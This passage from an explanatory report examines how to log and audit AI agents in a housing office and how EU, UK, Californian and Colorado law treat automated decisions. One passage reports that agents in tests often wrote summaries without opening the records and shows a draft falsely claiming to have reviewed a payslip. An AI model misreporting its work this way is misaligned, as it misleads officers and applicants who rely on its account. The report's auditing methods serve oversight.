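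However, this format does not require a person to authorise an action. In Sharif's worked example, a payment agent transfers £500, and the authorising record is the agent's own decision to "approve", with a confidence of 0.97. The format has an optional field for a human override, with the reason and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. It also has a record type for an agent referring a case to a person, but none for the person's answer. The housing office would have to add one, because that answer is the step that matters most to it.

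An intact chain proves that nobody has altered the records since the last hash was lodged, but not that the records were true when written or that the log is complete. The incorrect figure of 3,300 would enter the chain at step 2 and stay there unchanged. An event that no system recorded leaves no gap in the hashes, so the chain would not show whether the officer had asked a chatbot on her phone about the case.

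Sharif tries to reduce omissions by having the records written by a separate component, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools. He argues that this component has no incentive to leave anything out. The separation protects against a faulty agent, but not against an office that runs both the agent and the gateway and would rather not keep a certain record. Sharif also recommends that a compliance team or outside auditor control a second, append-only copy, which is the better safeguard. PROV can document this arrangement because it can treat a set of records as an entity with its own provenance, including who wrote it.

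The records need little storage. Sharif estimates 800 to 2,000 bytes for a record with optional fields. At 2,000 bytes each, seven records for each of 1,000 applications a month would take up 14 megabytes. An agent that makes many tool calls would produce many more records, and the documents themselves take more space, but an ordinary server could easily store both.

### Finding the letters that nobody approved

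Process mining looks for patterns across thousands of cases. It uses an event log that records at least a case number, an activity and a time for each event. From this log, software can draw the routes that cases actually took, group cases that followed the same route, and check each case against the process model.

A basic check for the housing office is to find every letter that went out without prior approval by an authorised officer. In SQL, the usual language for database queries, it could look like this:

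```
SELECT letter.case_id
FROM events AS letter
WHERE letter.activity = 'issue letter'
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1
    FROM events AS approval
    JOIN authorised_officers AS officer
      ON officer.id = approval.performer_id
    WHERE approval.case_id = letter.case_id
      AND approval.activity = 'approve'
      AND approval.output_id = letter.input_id
      AND approval.time < letter.time
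      AND approval.time BETWEEN officer.valid_from
                            AND officer.valid_to );
```

The query checks each letter for a matching approval. The approval must belong to the same case and come before the letter. It must also have produced the decision that the letter communicates, which catches drafts changed after approval. The person who gave it must have been on the list of authorised officers at the time. If no approval meets all these conditions, the case number appears in the results.

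Some results will be false alarms. If the letter system's clock runs a minute slow, a letter may appear to precede its approval. The query will also miss some failures, such as a temp approving cases under an officer's login. It would miss the applicant with the back payment too, because an authorised officer approved her refusal before it went out. To find cases like hers, the office could search for approvals where the officer never opened the payslip and the figure on the form differs from the extracted figure by more than, say, 10%.

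Ordinary process mining treats whoever performs a step as a passive resource, and AI agents' logs are usually in formats meant for software engineers. In *Agent Behavior Mining*, Vu, Körner and colleagues (2026) convert these logs into a standard event format that existing process mining tools can read. The format has separate events for user prompts, the start and finish of an agent's work, calls to a language model, tool use and handovers to another agent. It also stores costs and, where the model provides it, the text of its reasoning. All seven researchers work at SAP, a large business software company.

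The researchers tried it on a simulated coffee shop with four agents, all running on GPT-4.1, that took orders, managed stock, made drinks and handled refunds. The participants were eighteen practitioners, mostly consultants and enterprise architects. Eleven had no experience with AI or were beginners. After a half-hour briefing, they spent an hour dealing with the agents. This generated 371 cases, including failures that the researchers had induced. The participants then explored four dashboards for half an hour and answered a survey.

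The dashboards showed departures from the rules. In some cases the order agent skipped the step that calculates the total. For one group of similar orders, the barista agent estimated the preparation time before making the drink in 13 cases and skipped the estimate in 4. Such a difference may be harmless in a coffee shop, but an agent in a housing office could similarly check for a disability in most applications and skip the check in some, and nobody would notice from reading single files.

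Of the 18 participants, 14 chose these differences between cases as the most valuable insight, ahead of agent performance or compliance. Fifteen reported at least a moderate improvement in transparency, and 13 found the insights helpful or very helpful. The study shows that the conversion works and that practitioners like the result in a demonstration, but Vu and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone found more errors or made better decisions with the dashboards. They also acknowledge that failures induced in an invented shop may not resemble those in a real workplace.

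In Vu and colleagues' format, every event except the prompt belongs to an agent, so there is no place to record an officer's approval. They leave combining human tasks and agent decisions in one log to future work. The query for unapproved letters requires such a combined log.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and from when

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, a category that includes the uses listed in its Annex III, to technically allow for the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system after it goes on the market, and to monitor its operation in use, according to the full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*.

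The article specifies little about what each entry should contain. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those entries must cover the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. A housing system could satisfy the article without recording what the officer saw or whether she opened a document.

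Article 19 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers, the organisations that develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise (law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system (datenschutz notizen, *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*).

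None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| High-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
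| Products and safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Already in use, and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

If a housing office in the EU put a high-risk system into service in 2026 and never significantly changed its design, the office would not have to meet the EU AI Act's logging rules for that system until August 2030. Other laws may still require the office to keep records.

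Six months is also a short time to keep records of a housing decision. An office would have to keep a log from 10 November only until 10 May, but an applicant may not learn of the mistake until she applies again a year later. In the Sheffield travel pass case, the council needed a successful application from the previous year and no longer had it. An office would do better to keep step records for as long as someone can challenge the decision, and longer while a challenge is open.

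Sharif's draft is a poor guide to this law. It still gives August 2026 as the starting date, although it came after the amendment, and it presents the biometric list as a general requirement. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, but StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists it as a final draft on AI system logging, with common requirements and an information model for events. ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft EN 18229-1, both covered in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), are better places to look for the detail that Article 12 lacks.

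### Clicks, stated reasons and private data

The record of step 6 proves that someone using officer 14's account pressed "approve" 40 seconds after opening the case, but it can't show what she thought. A longer time wouldn't prove that she had considered the case, because she might have left the draft open while she took a phone call. Nor would a record that she opened the payslip prove that she read it. Logs are better at casting doubt on a judgement than at proving that someone made one. For example, an officer who never opened the payslip almost certainly didn't check the figure against it.

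The office could get stronger evidence by requiring the officer to type in the regular monthly pay from the payslip before the screen displays the model's figure. She would then probably notice the line for back pay, and her entry of 2,600 would conflict with the model's 3,300. At a minute per case, the extra step would take about 17 hours a month, or 6% of the two officers' time.

An AI agent's stated reasons need similar caution. The reasoning text in a log is also model output, so storing it proves that the model produced it but not that it describes what drove the result. Some models provide no reasoning text, and Vu and colleagues point out that an analyst can then see that an agent deviated from the process but not why.

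An investigator can check the agent's stated reasons in two ways that don't depend on its own account. The first is to compare them with the logged tool calls. If the draft includes the sentence "I have reviewed the payslip" and the log contains no request for that file, the sentence is false. The agents in Kozachek and Srivastava's tests often wrote summaries without opening the substantive records. The second is to run the step again with one input changed. If the agent still drafts a refusal when monthly pay is 2,600, income was probably not the real ground. A language model's output can vary from run to run, so this check takes several repetitions. It also works only if the office has kept the inputs and still has access to the same model version.

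The inputs that make these checks possible are also the most private part of the file. Souza and colleagues' software captures every prompt and response, so in a housing office it would copy applicants' payslips and family details into the log. Sharif instead bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit record, which holds only their hashes. A payslip's hash can confirm that a given file is the one the model read, but it can't show that 700 of the total was back pay. To be able to check that, the office must keep the payslip itself in a separate store with tighter access, which Sharif's design allows.

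A hash doesn't always hide the value it replaces. If a record contains the hash of a monthly income in whole pounds below 10,000, a computer can hash all 10,000 possible amounts almost instantly and find the one that matches. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this.

Deleting a record in response to a data protection request breaks the chain. Sharif's solution is to replace the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original hash and states the reason for the deletion. An outsider can then see that the office deleted something, but not whether it was a home address or proof of a mistake. The office should therefore also record who ordered each deletion, and suspend deletions in any case under challenge.

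Staff have reasons to worry about these logs too. Managers can use a record of which documents an officer opened, and for how long, to rank her against her colleagues. If they reward speed, they will push her towards the 40-second approval. If they set a minimum time, she can leave the payslip open and look at something else, which will make the log worse evidence than before. Sharif suggests identifying human operators by a pseudonym or role. A role alone would not be enough to find unauthorised approvals, because the office needs to know which officer acted. A pseudonym would work if the office kept the key to it separately and used it only to investigate a particular case.

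## When a decision counts as made by a machine alone

Officer 14 approved the refusal 40 seconds after opening the case, without looking at the form or the payslip. A decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. If her part was too small to meet that standard, the refusal was solely automated, even though her name is on it. That classification determines whether the office could lawfully decide the case that way and what it owed the applicant afterwards.

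Human involvement is meaningful only if, before the decision takes effect, a person understands the machine's output and has access to the case, time to consider it and the authority to change the result. The European and UK legislation doesn't spell out these conditions, so regulators and courts have had to supply them.

### The EU's ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch legal commentary, describes this as a ban with exceptions. *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025), by the law firm Covington, lists three. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards,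 or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The housing office would struggle to rely on a contract or consent. Automation is hardly necessary when two officers have about 17 minutes for each case, and someone who needs a home cannot easily withhold consent. If the refusal was solely automated, an office in the EU would probably need a national law authorising it.

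The article doesn't define "solely". Metikoš explains that, under guidelines from the European data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if it is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

### The UK's permission with safeguards

The UK had nearly the same rule until 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced it. The new text comes from *Automated decision-making*, section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation may now make significant decisions by solely automated means unless one of two restrictions applies, and it must provide safeguards for those decisions.

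Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of things like a person's health, finances or reliability. An officer who relies on the urgency score of 71 may therefore find it harder to show that her involvement was meaningful than one who relies on a pay figure, which she can check against a payslip.

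Article 22B contains two restrictions. First, an organisation can base a solely automated decision on health data or other sensitive categories of data only with explicit consent, or where there is a substantial public interest and the decision is also necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. This matters in housing because urgency often depends on illness or disability. The restriction may not cover the applicant's refusal, since the stated ground was income, but it would cover a decision that ranked her by a score drawn from medical letters. Second, organisations cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes, as their legal basis for automated decisions.

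Under Article 22C, the safeguards must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on which cases count as meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to accept or rule out a type of approval that a regulator would consider token.

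The same Act has a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. Under that test, Officer 14's decision would not count as entirely automated because she had a button to press, but the ordinary test requires her to have actually taken part.

The EU may loosen this rule. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal, published in November 2025, would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful, according to the trade news site PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). An organisation could then automate a decision even if a person was available to make it. That would weaken the argument that automation is unnecessary when two officers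 have time for every case. The proposal would not change the meaning of "solely". PPC Land still described the text as "in flux" in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the EU AI Act's logging duties, is a separate measure and is already law.

### What the UK regulator expects of a reviewer

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published its draft interpretation of the new articles for consultation on 31 March 2026. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The draft's criteria are good evidence of how the ICO reads the law, but they could change.

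The ICO's chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets out what a reviewer must do. She should assess the decision at a point when her review can affect the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. She also needs training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and she must consider the data and factors behind the decision. For the housing officer, adequate training would include knowing that the extraction model sometimes counts one-off payments as regular pay, but not how to build the model.

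In the ICO's example of enough human involvement, an employer's clocking-in system flags that someone has often been late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. This standard is fairly undemanding, since the manager uses the system's own data and the example doesn't mention asking the employee for an explanation. It still requires more than officer 14 did, because the manager looked at the records behind the flag, while the officer saw only the figure a model had taken from the payslip.

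Review must also come before the organisation applies the decision to the person. In another of the ICO's examples, a bank's system sets credit limits in real time and nobody looks at a case unless the customer challenges it. Those decisions lack meaningful human involvement. A later review may correct a mistake, but it doesn't change how the bank made the original decision. Designing the system doesn't count as meaningful involvement, because people did that long before the customer's case existed. Only entering the data for a system to decide on doesn't count either.

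The criteria apply to each decision. If the housing office's officers carefully checked 100 of the month's 1,000 applications and let the software decide the rest, the ICO would treat those 900 decisions as solely automated. The ICO also expects organisations to record how a person was involved. The office could use the step record for each approval to do this.

Neither the articles nor the ICO's criteria set a minimum review time, but the time spent is evidence of whether the reviewer could have done what the criteria require. An officer could open a payslip and compare one line with the extracted figure in 40 seconds, but she couldn't read a long medical history in that time.

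### When a rule is not a decision

The ICO also asks whether the system made a decision at all. If a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept, the software that rejects a card is only applying a choice a person already made. But a lettings platform does make a decision when it analyses an applicant's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour to determine whether they can rent an expensive property, because it makes a judgement about the applicant.

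On this reading, the office could argue that the people who set the income limit of 3,000 made the decision, and that the rule at step 3 only applied it. The argument is weak in this case because the refusal depended on an analysis of the applicant's personal data. Before the rule could run, an AI model had to work out her monthly pay from a payslip, and it got this wrong.

The distinction is harder to apply to systems that use only rules, such as the Dutch child benefit that rises automatically when a child turns 6. The ICO's card example suggests that whoever wrote the rule made that decision. But the ICO also holds that designing a system isn't meaningful involvement in the decisions it later makes, and the definition in Article 22A has no exception for simple rules. An organisation that uses a fixed rule to refuse people a home or a benefit would be unwise to rely on the card example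 alone.

### California's "substantially replace" test

California's test doesn't apply to a city housing office, because the state's Consumer Privacy Act covers businesses. Suppose instead that a private landlord, large enough for the Act to apply, uses the same seven steps to choose tenants. From 1 January 2027, regulations under the Act will cover technology that processes personal information and replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, including those about housing.

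The regulations define "substantially" in nearly the same all-or-nothing way as European law, although the word suggests a matter of degree. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

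These conditions overlap heavily with the ICO's. They don't say when the review must happen, but a landlord that sends a refusal before anyone reviews it has used the output to make a decision without a person. Like the UK, California allows such decisions and attaches duties to them, including notice and, with exceptions, a right to opt out. An earlier draft of the regulations also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency dropped that part, so a landlord whose staff really review each case falls outside the rules, however much the score influences them.

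### Uber's reviewers in court

Two Dutch courts reached opposite conclusions about the same reviewers at Uber. Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud after its software detected suspicious behaviour. The drivers asked for information about how the decision was made, and their request depended partly on whether the decision was solely automated.

In 2021 the lower court accepted that Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers were not made by a machine alone. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, two employees on Uber's risk team had to agree before the company deactivated a driver, and the court regarded this as human intervention.

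The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. Uber told the court that risk staff in Kraków investigated each case by hand after a fraud signal. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber failed to show that this was much more than a "purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers or given them a hearing. The court had no examples of the team contacting a driver after an initial block and using the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), from the EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence. WageIndicator also writes, in its paragraph on the ruling, that every case involved meaningful human intervention, but this contradicts its account of the court's reasoning and is probably an error.

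The lower court relied on Uber's procedure, but the appeal court wanted evidence of what the staff did. An office that can prove only that its rules require an officer's approval is therefore in a weak position. Having two reviewers doesn't solve the problem if neither can show what they considered. The housing office has detailed records, but they show that officer 14 never opened the payslip.

The court issued two other judgments that day, one on Uber and one on Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to Biber (2024) in *Between Humans and Machines*, the court treated several kinds of processing across the three cases as automated decisions: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud scores and deactivating accounts after suspected fraud. Metikoš reports that the court granted most of the drivers' requests for information but refused one driver's. The companies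 had to disclose the factors in a decision and their relative weight in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons. The court accepted that the companies had trade secrets, but it did not accept that these justified withholding everything.

### The 825 million euro fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber broke both the ban on solely automated decisions and the duty to inform drivers about them, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has since stopped the practices. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%.

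*Automated decisions* (2026), by the French authority CNIL, reports that Uber automated three kinds of driver deactivation: temporary blocks for suspected fraud, temporary blocks for low ratings, and permanent blocks for low ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reported for Reuters that the suspected frauds included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips with no intention of completing them.

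Uber disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not make them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. In 2021 it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings. Uber has appealed, and there was no final judgment when the European Data Protection Board published its summary on 8 October 2026. The Dutch authority had not published its full decision when it announced the fine, according to the compliance company Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026), so the evidence for the disputed finding on permanent deactivations was not yet public.

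The Dutch authority treated even the temporary blocks as decisions, because drivers lost income from the moment a block began. This is the most instructive part of the case for other institutions, which may think of a suspension as a holding measure and reserve human review for the final decision. If the housing office's software automatically suspended applicants from the register whenever two income figures differed, an officer's later review might also come too late for applicants who had missed an offer of a flat because of the suspension.

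The fine is less useful for judging officer 14. The authority found that nobody reviewed Uber's decisions at all, so it didn't have to say how much review would have been enough. The 2023 appeal ruling is closer to her case, because the company did have reviewers and the dispute was about what they did.

### Changing the officer's time and powers

The table applies the tests to the applicant's refusal, varying what the officer does and can do. The California column assumes the private landlord. The entries are interpretations of the texts, and no court has ruled on these facts.

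| What the officer does | EU and UK | California |
|---|---|---|
| Never sees the draft; software sends the refusal | Solely automated | No human involvement |
| Spends 40 seconds on the draft and the pay figure; could change the result | Probably solely automated | Probably no human involvement |
| Spends 40 seconds, but opens the payslip and compares the figures; could change the result | Probably meaningful | Probably human involvement |
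| Spends 17 minutes on the whole file, but can't change the result | Solely automated, unless someone with authority also reviews it | No human involvement, with the same exception |
| Spends 17 minutes and has full powers, but doesn't know what the score means | Doubtful if the score matters to the result | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Spends 5 minutes, understands the output, checks the payslip and has full powers | Meaningful | Human involvement |
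| Does the same 5-minute review a week after the letter goes out | Solely automated; the review may serve as a safeguard | No human involvement in the original decision |

The second and third rows have different answers although the time is the same. For this refusal, the answer depends mainly on whether the officer looked at the one document that could show the figure was wrong. In a case that depended on medical letters, 40 seconds would be too short for a proper review, whatever she opened.

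Spending more time on a file doesn't make up for lacking the authority to change the decision. Suppose the officer spends 17 minutes on the file, spots the back payment and writes a note, but only her manager can depart from the agent's draft. The manager's review may be enough if it involves reading the note and reconsidering the case. But if the manager approves whatever the agent drafted, neither of them has had the influence on the decision that the law requires.

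An officer can't always use her formal powers in practice. She may be entitled to change any draft, for example, but face a reprimand if she changes more than 2% of them. The ICO requires the ability to influence the outcome as well as the authority to alter it, and an office that penalises disagreement would have trouble showing that she had that ability.

An officer can also meet every condition and still get the case wrong. If she opens the payslip, misreads the back payment as overtime and approves the refusal, the decision still counts as human. The applicant would then have to challenge it like any other mistaken decision, without the specific safeguards for automated ones.

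### The incentive to add a token reviewer

The main objection to these tests is that too much depends on a single threshold. An organisation whose decision meets the test faces a ban in the EU, or extra duties in the UK and California, but these rules don't apply if the decision falls just short, even if the machine did nearly all the work. The cheapest way to avoid the rules is to hire someone to press "approve". At 40 seconds a case, approving all 1,000 applications would take the housing office about 11 hours a month, compared with about 83 hours if someone reviewed each for five minutes.

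The Amsterdam court held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this limit, arguing that those affected also need an explanation when a person formally decides but an algorithm plays a crucial supporting role. The Austrian data protection authority took the broader view in 2020, when it granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

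Regulators say that adding a token reviewer doesn't stop a decision from counting as made by a machine alone. According to the ICO, human involvement must be "active and not just a token gesture". In a 2025 consultation draft, the Dutch authority argued that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when warranted, PPC Land reports. The Amsterdam court applied the same principle when it rejected Uber's account of its risk team.

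Counting a decision as automated when the human review is only symbolic is a good answer to the easiest form of evasion, provided that somebody checks the reviews. An applicant who receives a letter with an officer's name on it has no reason to suspect that the officer approved the decision in 40 seconds. The Uber drivers had a union's help and still needed an appeal to establish that the reviews were symbolic. Most people who are refused a flat will not get that far. The rule therefore works best where organisations must keep records of each review and regulators inspect them without waiting for a complaint.

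Offices also have a stronger incentive in the EU than in the UK to pretend that a person makes the decision. A British housing office that admits its refusals are automated can usually continue, as long as it provides the safeguards and doesn't use sensitive data without a permitted ground. An EU office without an exception must either stop or add a reviewer, and a real review takes more than seven times as much staff time as a token one. But the UK approach lets an office remove the reviewer altogether, so some applicants will lose a real check that the EU rule would have preserved.

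Lawmakers have required a person to make some decisions. Kaamel notes that the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, requires humans to decide whether to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Companies therefore can't choose between automating these decisions with safeguards and adding a reviewer, but a company could still try to comply by having someone approve the system's decisions without reviewing them.

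None of these replies covers a conscientious reviewer who reads the file, has full authority and still follows the machine almost every time. Her review is more than a token one, so her decisions are not solely automated, even though the applicant's result may depend almost entirely on a score. To cover such cases, courts and lawmakers have to consider how much the output influenced the result, as the EU's Court of Justice did with credit scores in its SCHUFA ruling and as Colorado does with its test of material influence.

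## How much influence turns a recommendation into the decision

Suppose two housing officers each follow the agent's draft in 95 of 100 cases. Both read the file and have full authority to disagree, so European and UK law would treat their decisions as human. One would have reached nearly all the same results without the draft. The other reads each file looking for support for whatever the draft proposes, and could usually have found support for the opposite. The agent has very little influence on the first officer's decisions and a great deal on the second's, but neither their rate of agreement with it nor a test of whether a person took part would show the difference.

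### Measuring influence

The influence of a recommendation on a case is the difference it makes to the probability of refusal:

```
influence = P(refusal, if the system recommends refusal)
          − P(refusal, if the system recommends approval)
```

Suppose the first officer would refuse a weak application 92% of the time when given a refusal draft and 88% of the time when given an approval draft, with everything else about the case the same. The recommendation's influence is the difference, 0.04. If the second officer's figures are 95% and 20%, the influence is 0.75. A value of 1 would mean that the recommendation settles the case.

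Nobody can observe both quantities in this subtraction for the same application, because each application gets only one recommendation. But an office can estimate part of the difference by hiding the recommendation from the officer in a random selection of cases, while the system still produces one.

Suppose the housing agent recommends refusal in its drafts for 400 of the month's 1,000 applications, and the office hides 100 of those drafts from officers at random. Officers refuse 276 of the 300 applicants whose drafts they see (92%) and 70 of the 100 whose drafts they don't (70%). Random selection should make the two groups of applicants similar, so the gap of 22 percentage points estimates how much seeing a draft raised the refusal rate. With numbers this small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 32 points. If it is 22 points, officers refused about 66 more of the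 300 applicants than they would have without seeing the drafts.

This experiment compares a refusal draft with no draft, while the full measure compares a refusal draft with an approval draft. An office can't show its officers false recommendations in real cases, but it could in practice files. If an approval draft never makes an officer more likely to refuse than no draft would, the full measure for those 400 cases is at least 22 points.

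The result also depends on what the office hides. If it had hidden only the draft for the applicant with the back payment, the officer would still have seen the figure of 3,300 and the "over the limit" flag, and would probably have refused her anyway. The draft would seem to have almost no influence, although the extraction model's mistake determined the outcome. An office therefore needs to measure each AI step separately, starting with the ones that look clerical.

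Officers may follow a model because it is usually right, so a high value doesn't prove that the system is bad. An average over 400 cases also doesn't establish what happened in any one of them. Courts and regulators have to classify individual decisions, usually without an experiment, so they look for indirect evidence of influence.

### When a credit score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice considered how much influence turns a score into a decision in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA supplied the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only provided information and that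 the lenders made the decisions.

The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal of a consumer loan in almost every case.

The Court of Justice was mainly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the lender, which might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because it had made no decision. Under the ruling, SCHUFA itself must qualify for one of the exceptions to the ban on automated decisions.

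If a housing office buys its urgency scores from an outside company, the binding step may therefore be step 4, before any officer opens the file. The ruling is less clear about a score that an office calculates itself, since the applicant can then put all her questions to one organisation. It also gives no threshold for "strongly" and doesn't settle the case of an officer who reviews the whole file and still nearly always follows the score.

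The finding that lenders refuse almost everyone with a poor score doesn't prove that the score causes the refusals, because the missed payments that lower a score would also worry a lender who had never seen it. It is still reasonable to infer that the score causes refusals for consumer loans, where the lender often has little other information. The same inference would be less reliable for an officer with a detailed file.

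### People removed before anyone looks

A filter can have complete influence over the applications it removes, even when a person carefully makes the final choice. Suppose a landlord gets 200 applications for a flat, a model ranks them, and an officer receives the top 20. She interviews all 20 and picks a tenant without looking at the scores. She chose among the 20 herself, but the model rejected the other 180. If the record contains only her choice, she will appear to have rejected those 180 people in favour of a better applicant.

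A ranking has the same effect without formally removing anyone if staff never reach the end of the list. A housing office with 1,000 applicants and 100 homes may never make an offer to the person ranked 600th, and because it never formally refuses her either, there is no refusal for anyone to review.

A default can turn a recommendation into the decision when nobody acts. If software sends any draft that nobody has touched for five days, the agent's recommendation becomes the decision whenever the officer is on leave that long. A milder default lets an officer accept a refusal with one click but requires a written justification to change it. The officer still decides, but agreeing takes much less work than disagreeing.

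An office can also estimate how much influence these arrangements have. The landlord could add five randomly chosen applicants from the bottom 180 to each shortlist, without marking them. If the officer never picks any of them in several years of lettings, the filter probably changes little. If she picks them about as often as the applicants the model shortlisted, the model is deciding who gets a home among people she considers equally suitable. For a default, the office could randomly vary which option the screen preselects.

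The office should record each removal as a decision and note the model version and the score or rule that caused it. Otherwise, the records of what the model did will omit the people it affected most.

### What Colorado's law covers

Colorado has gone furthest in making an AI system's influence on a decision a legal test. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas including jobs, home rentals and purchases, loans, insurance and public benefits. The new law, which the governor signed on 14 May according to the law blog Byte Back (2026), replaces a 2024 law that never took effect.

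The Act regulates automated decision-making technology that materially influences a consequential decision. Material influence has two parts:

- the output is a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, that someone uses in making the decision
- the output affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying, or otherwise meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision.

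Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

The second part can be read in two ways. "Affects the outcome" suggests that a score has material influence only if the result would have been different without it. But the list that follows includes scoring and recommending as ways of affecting an outcome, and its last item concerns how someone makes a decision, not what they decide. On this second reading, nearly any score an officer uses would have material influence.

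Colorado's threshold is far lower than California's, which a business crosses only if nobody with real involvement makes the decision. Colorado's Act also covers more organisations. It sets no minimum size and applies to nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*. The Act binds a "person doing business in Colorado", a term that more clearly covers a private landlord than a city housing office, although public benefits are on the Act's list.

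In Europe, a real human review takes a decision out of Article 22. Colorado's Act instead defines "meaningful human review" as something a person can request after an adverse outcome, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". A careful review before the decision doesn't automatically exempt the landlord, but it may help show that the output was only a minor factor.

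Crossing the threshold brings duties to give notice, explain and reconsider, each with a deadline, but it doesn't make the decision unlawful. This makes a low threshold easier to defend than it would be in the EU, where crossing it triggers a ban with exceptions.

### Two standards for a score of 82

The Act lets the attorney general clarify material influence through presumptions and examples. In August 2026, his office proposed two possible standards in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026).

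Standard 1 treats a factor as trivial only if its impact on the outcome is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", so the output may count as material even if other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a factor is trivial unless it is substantial, and it may be trivial if independent factors "played a significantly larger role".

Both begin by presuming that an output is a material influence if it sets a threshold, limits the options, or produces a score, recommendation or other inference, and three conditions are met. The output must concern the individual, the decision-maker must have reviewed it or received data that it screened, and it must be consistent with the outcome. Because the second condition includes screened data, the presumption can also apply to filters. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*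 that the description fits most applicant screening tools and résumé-ranking software.

The standards differ in what a landlord or employer can use to rebut the presumption. Under Standard 1, they can use evidence that the output had no real part in the decision. For example, the decision-maker may have recorded her own judgment before the output was available, never viewed the output, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off that determined the outcome. Under Standard 2, they can show that she independently reviewed substantial other information that supports the outcome, and that she had the authority and subject knowledge to decide on that basis.

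The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, published with the notice, gives the example of a landlord whose model scores a tenant 82 out of 100 for the likelihood of damaging the property. Suppose an officer working for this landlord sees the score, reads the applicant's file for ten minutes, and agrees that the landlord should refuse her.

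| What the officer does | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
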